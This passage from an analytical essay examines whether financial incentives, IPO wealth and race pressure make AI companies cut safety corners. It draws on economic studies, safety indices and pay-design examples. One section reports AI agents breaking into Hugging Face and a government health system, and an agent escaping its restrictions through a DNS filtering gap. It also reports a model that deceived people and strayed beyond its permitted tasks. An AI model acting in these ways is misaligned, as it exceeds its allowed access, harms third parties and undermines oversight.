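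| Each doubling of consumption adds | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Going from fast growth to unlimited wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk of extinction, unless people value each doubling of wealth about equally. Longer lives change it a lot, because extinction also takes away years of life, and an extra year doesn't lose its value just because people are already rich.

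The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much benefit as the last and the yearly risk is 2 percent, the average American would refuse the gamble, but someone who consumes half as much would accept it for about five years, at a total risk of 10 percent. Most founders of AI companies are already very rich, so a wish to consume more is a poor explanation for any willingness to gamble with extinction. Fame, power or the hope of a much longer life would explain it better.

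Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, and noted that waiting until AI is safer might be better than either using it now or giving it up. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option to pause to the model, and according to a 2025 correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

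### Betting on a much longer life

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching now is better for them than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years, which is still more than 40.

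But a company can also delay its launch. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting a little over nine years, until the danger is down to 18.6 percent, is better than either.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before launching it. The plan depends on the developer pausing, and Bostrom notes that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

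Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered Bostrom's paper in a newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". That is stronger than Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom considered only people alive today and warned in his introduction to an online version that other factors would matter in deciding what is best overall. When readers objected to this narrow focus, he replied that he would not argue it was the correct one.

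### Who agrees to the gamble?

Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a patient can refuse surgery. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances, applies this to himself. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he lives to 65.

Bostrom also points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Many people also care about their relatives, so a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Future generations have no say, and Bostrom's calculation leaves them out.

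AI leaders would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason to be careful. If everyone had the same prospects and preferences, a leader who thought only of personal survival might choose the level of risk that everyone else wanted. But the people who launch the system could gain unusual wealth and glory, and some may be unusually willing to gamble. A leader can sincerely accept a 10 percent risk and still impose it on billions of people who would have refused.

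### When pay changes the estimate

There is good experimental evidence that incentives can change how professionals rate risk. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited experienced loan officers from Indian banks to judge real applications for small business loans. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which approved borrowers had later fallen behind on their payments.

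The experiment covered more than 14,000 decisions by 206 officers. The researchers assigned pay schemes at random. Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that the borrower didn't repay, and 10 rupees for rejecting an application. Under another scheme, they earned a bonus for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower repaid it.

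The bonus for volume raised the approval rate from 71 percent to about 79 percent. It also led the officers to rate the same applicants as safer credit risks, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results. The ratings didn't affect the officers' pay, and the researchers had told them that the staff running the experiment would never review the ratings. The extra approvals may therefore not have been only a knowing choice to take the money.

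Cole and colleagues couldn't tell why the ratings changed. Officers may have looked less hard for problems, although the researchers found no clear drop in the number of sections officers read. Officers may have wanted their ratings to match their approvals so that they wouldn't look bad. Or they may have persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good ones. In each case, a bank that relied on these ratings could have ended up with worse loans that were rated safer.

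The effect on ratings was modest, but a loan is much easier to judge than a new AI system, and hope can influence a judgment more when the evidence is unclear. Hiring level-headed people might not solve the problem, because Cole and colleagues found that loan officers' responses to incentives didn't depend on how optimistic, overconfident or risk-averse they were.

### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

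They sampled mid-level managers from the guest list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared the managers with lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate and financial analysts who didn't cover homebuilders. Anyone who expected a crash should at least have avoided buying more housing between 2004 and 2006.

The managers instead bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups. They also sold many recently bought homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

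The managers could have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares. The study also can't show that their pay made them optimistic, because optimists may have been more likely to choose the job. Still, it is fairly good evidence against the idea that most of them sold investors products they expected to fail. AI employees who keep most of their wealth in their company's shares may be just as sincere, but that is only weak evidence that the company is safe.

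### How denial spreads

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modeled how a whole group can come to ignore bad news. The members work on a joint project and learn that it may do more harm than good. Each can accept the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. People who carry on can enjoy feeling hopeful for a while, but they waste their effort and add to the harm.

Suppose a researcher sees a test result suggesting that a new model is dangerous. The result is fairly easy to accept if the researcher's colleagues will take it seriously. But if they will press on regardless, accepting it means expecting a disaster that the researcher can't prevent, so denying it is more tempting. Denial therefore spreads among colleagues when one person's denial makes things worse for the others.

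If we leave out discounting and any direct cost of ignoring the news, a group can stay realistic when

```
s ≤ (c + αH) / G
```

and can stay in denial when

```
s ≥ (c + αH) / [q(G + H) − αH]
```

- s is how much people enjoy looking forward to a payoff, compared with receiving it.
- c is what each person's work costs that person.
- G is what each person gains if everyone works on a good project, and H is what each loses if everyone works on a harmful one.
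- α is the share of that gain or loss that depends on a person's own work.
- q is the chance that the news will be good.

Suppose c is 1, H is 5, α is 0.2 and q is 0.9. If G is 10, the group can stay realistic when s is at most 0.2 and can stay in denial when s is at least 0.16, so a group with an s of 0.1 will be realistic. If only G rises, to 100, both limits fall to about 0.02 and the same group will be in denial. If c and H also rise tenfold, the limits return to 0.2 and 0.16, so here too only the proportions between G, c and H matter.

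In Bénabou's model, beliefs also spread from leaders to their staff, because a leader's mistakes harm the staff more than the staff's mistakes harm the leader. Groups are most at risk when they work with new and complex technology that usually pays off but could end in disaster, and when members can't easily escape the consequences. An AI researcher can resign but would still be exposed to a global catastrophe.

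The evidence for the model comes mostly from case studies. Enron employees, for example, held an average of 58 percent of their pension savings in company shares, and most never sold them. This looks like real belief in the company, though people also keep shares out of habit or loyalty.

Jones said in SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise* that AI's developers acknowledge it could matter more than electricity and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But someone can believe that AI in general is dangerous and still be too confident that the next model is safe, especially when delaying it seems to mean giving up a great deal.

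### Fear of coming second

People can also exaggerate what they would lose by waiting. The biologists who did hastier work on important proteins had a reason to fear their rivals, but *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that such fears were far too strong. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, then compared their answers with what had happened to similar projects. The survey had 877 respondents (Kellogg Insight, *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, 2025).

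| | What biologists expected | What happened in similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 66% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | No more than 21% |

Across all projects, the chance of losing at this stage was only 3 percent. Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16 percent from the biologists' estimates and less than 2 percent from the data. Some of the gap may arise because the biologists were thinking of kinds of competing work that the data don't capture.

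A mistake like this could matter a lot to an AI company. In the testing model, a developer whose rival has a 2 percent chance of launching first each month tests for more than four months and launches with an 18 percent risk. If the developer wrongly believes the chance is 6 percent, it tests for about a month and a half and launches with a 31 percent risk.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies make this mistake. They have better information than the biologists in one respect, because they release models often and can see how many customers leave when a rival launches first. They could check their own judgment by writing down what they expect to lose from each delay and comparing it with what they actually lost. But ordinary product launches can't test the largest fear, that the first company to build a system capable of improving itself will take everything, so that fear could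 last for years.

### Must a careful company stay in front?

Some people who worry about AI think a careful company should stay in front, because otherwise a careless one will build the most powerful systems. Amodei makes a similar argument about democracies and autocracies. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on several claims that could each be false.

The argument that a careful company should join the race depends on the assumption that other companies will build the technology soon anyway. There are several capable rivals, which supports this assumption, but their speed isn't fixed. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slowed down, the other two also did less research. A careful company that joins may also draw money and talent into the race and make its rivals hurry.

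The company must also be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. Its own opinion is weak evidence of this, since three companies can each believe they are the most careful, and at least two must be wrong. Comparing how long the companies test, what they publish and when they have delayed a launch would be much better evidence.

Being in front must also make AI safer. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest on the most advanced systems, which supports this, and a leader may have more influence over regulation and industry standards. A lead also gives a company time for testing, but if a company with a two-month lead launches as soon as it can, the lead hasn't made its AI any safer.

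Even if all this is true, the company can lose the benefit by hurrying. Suppose its launch would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and a rival's would carry a 30 percent risk. If the company has a 30 percent chance of launching first, the overall risk is 24 percent. Raising that chance to 50 percent cuts the overall risk to 20 percent. But if hurrying also raises the two launch risks to 14 and 34 percent, the overall risk returns to 24 percent.

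A company can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any shortcut. If it believes it would otherwise lose to a rival willing to launch at a 34 percent risk, it can justify launching at 33 percent. Its rival may be reasoning the same way. Overestimating the harm from delay makes this worse, because every small pause then seems like losing the race. The argument also supports doing what would make the company's owners richest, so even its leaders may find it hard to know whether they believe it for good reasons.

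A company can guard against this by stating in advance what level of risk or what test result would make it stop, even if a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was such a promise. A company that wants to lead only for safety's sake should also welcome enforceable limits on everyone, since these would reduce the need to stay in front. Many AI employees have asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is consistent with that view.

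## What have AI companies done as the stakes have grown?

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders and staff could start to spend a payoff they had only hoped for until then. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from private investors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This broke the record SpaceX had set in June by raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

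Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's IPO, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Later that month, the company's value fell toward $1 trillion, or roughly $55 a share, a third below the IPO price.

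### Who stands to gain, and in what form?

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion after the listing. They plan to give away 80 percent of their stakes, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit.

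A founder who pledges 80 percent of $20 billion in shares to charity keeps $4 billion. If the share price falls by a tenth, the founder loses $400 million instead of $2 billion, and the charities lose the other $1.6 billion. The pledge therefore weakens a selfish reason to protect the share price, but a founder who cares a lot about the charities has almost as strong a reason as before. A risky launch may even be easier to justify when most of the money will go to good causes.

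NPR put the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. The average for employees other than the founders is about $17 million if that figure includes the founders' stakes, and about $44 million if it doesn't. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

The fall in the share price would most affect the incentives of anyone who received new options at the listing. With shares at $55, an option to buy at the first day's closing price of $97 pays nothing unless the price rises by more than three-quarters, so its holder has little to lose from a gamble.

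Anthropic also pays well in cash, advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers (Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money makes it harder to keep people who care about the mission. Interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who want only the money, but a candidate who wants the job can easily guess the answer the interviewers want.

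Payoffs differ at other companies. OpenAI let its staff sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, although Altman held no shares when the company restructured that month. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. AI researchers at Google and Meta hold shares in companies that earn most of their profit from advertising, so they would lose a smaller part of their wealth from a failure in AI. Chinese developers have raised much less. Z.ai raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised from the public.

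### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, reviewed nine AI developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

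The companies mostly cited their rivals as the reason. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, told *Time* in February 2026 that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce the change publicly and to check that it wouldn't add much to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

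A company that holds back a dangerous model may not protect many people if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. But if every company's promise to pause depends on what the others do, each can find that its condition hasn't been met. In mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but none promised to go first.

The frameworks also became broader as they became looser. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic promised outside audits. This broader coverage suggests that the companies were becoming more careful, but the lack of a firm commitment to stop suggests the opposite. That commitment matters more than coverage when stopping is expensive, because a company can cover every topic without giving up a launch.

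These changes fit the weak claim better than the strong one, since the stated reason was competition rather than the size of the expected payoff. But a company would rather blame its rivals than admit to wanting the money, so its response to rules that bind everyone is a better test than the reason it gives. A company that only fears falling behind should welcome such rules.

By that test, the leaders' recent statements are encouraging. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI surpasses people and said that shared standards would keep careful companies from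 losing out.

OpenAI's proposal is much vaguer, however. It doesn't mention government, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and one measure it suggests for setting the limits is hard to compare between companies. The Future of Life Institute also found that the positions OpenAI and Google took on bills didn't match their leaders' statements about safety. In the *Beijing News* article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, 罗 (2026) pointed out that a slowdown might suit the leading companies, since the firms calling for one are those developing AI fastest.

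### Shorter tests and late reports

The clearest report of shortened testing is the April 2025 *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Testers who once had months to examine a new model said they now had days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and thought it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests can quickly check for known dangers but are less likely to find new ones.

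Several safety reports also came late or not at all that spring and summer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks afterward. Google said it had tested the model but considered the release experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a report in August, although one of its advisers said the company had tested for dangerous abilities before the launch.

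The record since then is more mixed. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and strong use of outside testers. But the institute also urged OpenAI to assess a model before its own staff used it widely. That advice proved sound, because OpenAI's most serious failures of 2026 happened inside the company.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then set up new alarms. In September, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions. The agent was supposed to identify an article's author using only the blog posts and biographies provided. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to 罗, the agent first tested the connection by asking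 for the capital of France.

The new alarms detected this within 15 minutes. Training should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and confused staff took two and a half hours to shut it down by hand. Another monitoring system might have caught earlier attempts, but OpenAI wasn't using it in that training environment. By mid-September the company had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had waited until September to report that an agent had entered a government health system in June.

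OpenAI fell short of its own emergency plan here, which meets one of the tests for corner-cutting. But it had paid for the alarms, and they worked. Its failure to stop training looks more like a mistake from moving too fast for its own procedures than a decision to save money. The delay in telling Australia is harder to excuse, though OpenAI was searching through many old records and may not have found the case until later.

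### Two resignations and a lawsuit

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged the company's current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The two seem to disagree more about whether a responsible company should keep building AI than about the danger.

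David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Other critics are harsher. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its original vision.

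Resignations are informative because people who have worked on safety inside a company know a lot that outsiders don't. But the most worried employees are the most likely to quit and speak out, while satisfied ones rarely make the news. A company that hires hundreds of people because they worry about AI should also expect more such resignations than one that hires nobody like them. Coxon's departure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is more careless than, say, xAI. Robinson's complaint is more directly relevant to safety practice, since Robinson was in charge of telling the public about it.

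California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

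The suit is an accusation that a court may reject, but it could produce much better evidence than is available now. Lawyers can demand internal documents, which could reveal whether OpenAI's managers knew about the weak safeguards and what they thought fixing them would cost. Similar documents made it possible to work out whether polluting had been profitable for DuPont.

### What has restraint cost?

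The companies have also held back products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations. The model could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public in June, so it gave up about two months of wider sales. Some of those sales might have cost it a lot, since customers could have used the model to attack banks or hospitals, so restricting it was probably the right business decision as well as the careful one.

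The US government prompted some of the restrictions that followed. It ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Limiting a release at the government's request is evidence about the government's caution rather than OpenAI's.

In September OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) described internal researchers finding risks serious enough to stop the launch. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its permitted tasks.

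OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed it by several weeks. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and businesses don't want an agent that lies to them or opens the wrong files. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch, but weaker evidence of what would happen if customers couldn't see the danger.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some performance. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so removing the material before release was one of its few chances to limit misuse. The new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced,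 which had scored 33 percent.

Anthropic's most recent step may be the most expensive. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 employees also moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 2 percent of the staff, but a larger share of the researchers.

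Gan's model roughly estimates what the delay costs. If three companies are evenly matched, falling six weeks behind lowers one company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 30.9 percent. With a $300 billion prize, that costs it about $7 billion in expected winnings. The true figure could be very different, because Gan had to guess how much a head start is worth, and the delay may shrink if better security makes later work faster. Still, Anthropic made a real sacrifice, after dropping its promise to pause and within weeks of its listing. The critics who expected shareholders to make such a delay impossible have so far been wrong in this case.

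OpenAI paused the training of its most capable model in September and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though it didn't say how large. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training frees chips to serve customers, which would have offset some of the disadvantage.

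OpenAI also decided not to list its shares in 2026, because it still had a lot of safety work to do. Waiting could be costly when a close rival has just raised $107 billion. But it may also have been in OpenAI's financial interest, since investors might not have paid much for a company whose agents had repeatedly broken into other people's computers.

The leading companies will accept a few weeks of delay and give up some sales and performance for safety. Nobody has yet seen one of them give up first place, or cancel a profitable model that was dangerous in ways customers wouldn't notice. Their willingness to make smaller sacrifices only partly indicates what they would do in those cases, which are the ones critics worry about most.

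### How outside reviewers compare the companies

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 aspects of safety practice, including testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The table shows their grades as numbers, where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and anything below about 0.7 is an F. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

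| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

Scores fell for seven of the eight companies that were scored twice, but only xAI's and DeepSeek's fell by half a point or more. The changes among the highest-scoring companies are too small to mean much. Between the two scores, the institute also added one reviewer and two topics, serious incidents and military use.

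An important change at a company can barely affect its overall score. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. It still led in five of the six areas, but the reviewers asked it to restore the promise. The best grade any company received for planning for the most extreme dangers was a D+.

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. That helps companies that write a lot about safety. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, which could account for part of the drop in its grade. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

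Two newer ratings avoid this problem by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that tests how models behave as autonomous agents. Results on that tracker differed widely between models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. These tests can catch a company that makes its models look better in its reports than they are. But they can't detect a canceled safety test or an ignored warning, so they don't replace the study of how companies behave.

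### Does care follow the money, the race, the founders or the law?

The companies with the most to gain tend to have the best safety grades, the reverse of the pattern we would see if a larger expected payoff made companies less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at the top, while Mistral and DeepSeek, which investors value far less highly, are at the bottom. Anthropic's grade also held steady while its value rose fast. The makers of open-weight models give away much of what they could charge for, yet their models did worst in the tracker Whitehead described.

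This is only moderate evidence against the strong claim. A rich company can afford more testers and more people to write reports. But it may still fall further short of the care its models need than a poor company does, because its models are more powerful. A C+ for the maker of the world's most capable model could be more worrying than an F for a company whose models do little that others can't.

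Companies' positions in the race fit the grades somewhat better. The three leaders are also the three most careful, and in theory, companies that are behind will cut more corners. Meta is an exception because it trails the leaders but improved, perhaps because its advertising business gives it a lot to lose from an accident. But xAI still got an F, even though it now belongs to SpaceX, which also has valuable businesses to protect. The leaders' changes to their pause promises suggest that close competition makes even careful companies less willing to commit themselves.

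Founder control doesn't predict much about a company's safety grade. Anthropic's founders have a large say in who sits on its board, while Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold most of the votes at Meta and SpaceX, and these companies' grades range from first place to failing. Companies with richer founders don't always score lower, either. Anthropic's founders have more than $20 billion each and Sam Altman had no shares in OpenAI, yet Anthropic scores higher. Founders' beliefs seem to matter more than their control or stock, but Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so stated beliefs aren't a reliable guide.

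The law seems to affect what companies publish. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and all five of the American companies had one. The institute was still asking Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks. It thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected the rules they work under, rather than their own initiative. But the law hadn't made xAI careful, and Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. The EU didn't gain its main powers to enforce those rules on general AI models until August 2026, after the institute had collected its evidence.

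Rules are now tightening quickly in the United States too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. If the companies' practices improve in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement was voluntary.

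### Why one industry's history can't settle the question

Nine companies are too few to separate four explanations that overlap so much. The three companies with the highest grades are the closest to the frontier of AI capability, have a great deal to gain from AI and attract a lot of scrutiny. Any of these could help explain their grades. There is also no comparison group, because every company that trains the most capable models expects very large profits from them.

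Comparing the same company in different years doesn't let us tell the explanations apart either, because the expected payoff, the danger, the competition and governments' interest all grew at the same time.

The companies that reveal the most about themselves can look the worst. About 24 cases of misbehavior by OpenAI's agents are known because OpenAI searched its records and published the result. Another company that reports no incidents may have safer agents or may not have looked, so comparing the two totals would penalize OpenAI for its openness.

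Anthropic recruited many of its first employees from people already worried about AI, and it still tries to screen out applicants who care mostly about money. Its behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary company would respond to the same financial stakes. Growth could weaken the protection this hiring provides, because thousands of people have joined since the company became valuable and the most worried employees can leave.

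A somewhat better comparison may soon be possible. Anthropic now has to report to shareholders every quarter, while OpenAI remains private for now. The two have similar products and rivals and face much the same laws. If Anthropic's testing gets shorter near the end of a quarter and OpenAI's doesn't, that would be evidence that the share price is responsible. The comparison would still be imperfect, because OpenAI said it was delaying its listing to work on safety, and a company that does so may be more careful for other reasons.

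## Which pay designs reduce the danger?

A company can change how carefully its executives test a model by changing how it pays them. Suppose an executive must choose between launching a model now and testing it for six more months. An immediate launch carries a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and testing lowers that to 5 percent. The company's shares trade at $100. They will rise to $150 soon after an immediate launch, but only to $140 after a delayed one, because some customers will have gone to a rival. Investors don't know about the possible fault, which would emerge after two years and bankrupt the company.

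| How the company pays the executive | Average pay from launching now | Average pay from testing first | Choice that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 options to buy at $100, used after one year | $5 million | $4 million | Launch |
| The same options, used after three years | $4 million | $3.8 million | Launch |
| 50,000 shares, sold after one year | $7.5 million | $7 million | Launch |
| 50,000 shares, sold after three years | $6 million | $6.65 million | Test |
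| $5 million in cash, owed in three years | $4 million | $4.75 million | Test |
| The options used after three years, plus a $2 million personal penalty for a fault | $3.6 million | $3.7 million | Test |

A longer wait changes the shareholder's choice but not the option holder's, because the option holder can lose only the gain above $100. Any personal penalty above about $1.3 million would make the option holder test.

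Competition weakens most of these designs. If a closer rival meant the shares would reach only $120 after a delay, even the executive who had to keep shares for three years would earn more by launching now. The penalty needed to change the option holder's mind would rise to $14 million. Only the executive with deferred cash would still choose to test, because that pay depends on the company's survival, not its share price.

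### Pay that executives lose if the company fails

The deferred cash in the example is a form of inside debt, which is money a company owes its executives and will pay later, such as a pension. This makes the executives lenders to the company, and they lose the money if it fails.

The earlier firm has $90 million in assets and $100 million in debts, and its bet on average gains its owners $15 million and costs its lenders $30 million. A manager who owns a tenth of the shares gains an average of $1.5 million from the bet. If the firm also owes that manager more than 5 percent of its total debt, the manager loses more as a lender than they gain as an owner, and so does better by playing safe.

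A bonus for keeping the firm solvent would make things worse here, because the firm is certain to default if it plays safe and the manager can earn the bonus only by betting. Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that debt works better than such bonuses because its value depends on how much is left in a bankruptcy, not just on whether one happens. But they think managers usually need a larger proportion of the firm's shares than of its debt to give them a reason to work hard.

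In an article for the World Economic Forum (2016), Edmans explained why two simpler remedies fall short. Lenders can limit how much a firm invests, but this blocks good investments along with bad ones. A firm can also limit how many shares its executives own, but this gives them less reason to make the firm succeed. Edmans and Liu (2010) noted that the insurer AIG had tied some pay to the value of its debt.

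The evidence mostly fits the theory. In *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment*, Cassell, Huang and colleagues examined whether chief executives with large amounts of inside debt protect it by taking less risk. These executives' companies had steadier share prices, borrowed less, spent less on research, spread their business more widely and held assets that were easier to sell. These are correlations, and they may arise because cautious executives prefer companies that offer good pensions.

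Lower research spending is a worrying side effect for an AI company because the cuts could include safety research. Some companies also let executives choose how to invest their deferred pay. An executive who invests it in assets that hold their value when the company does badly has much less reason to be careful.

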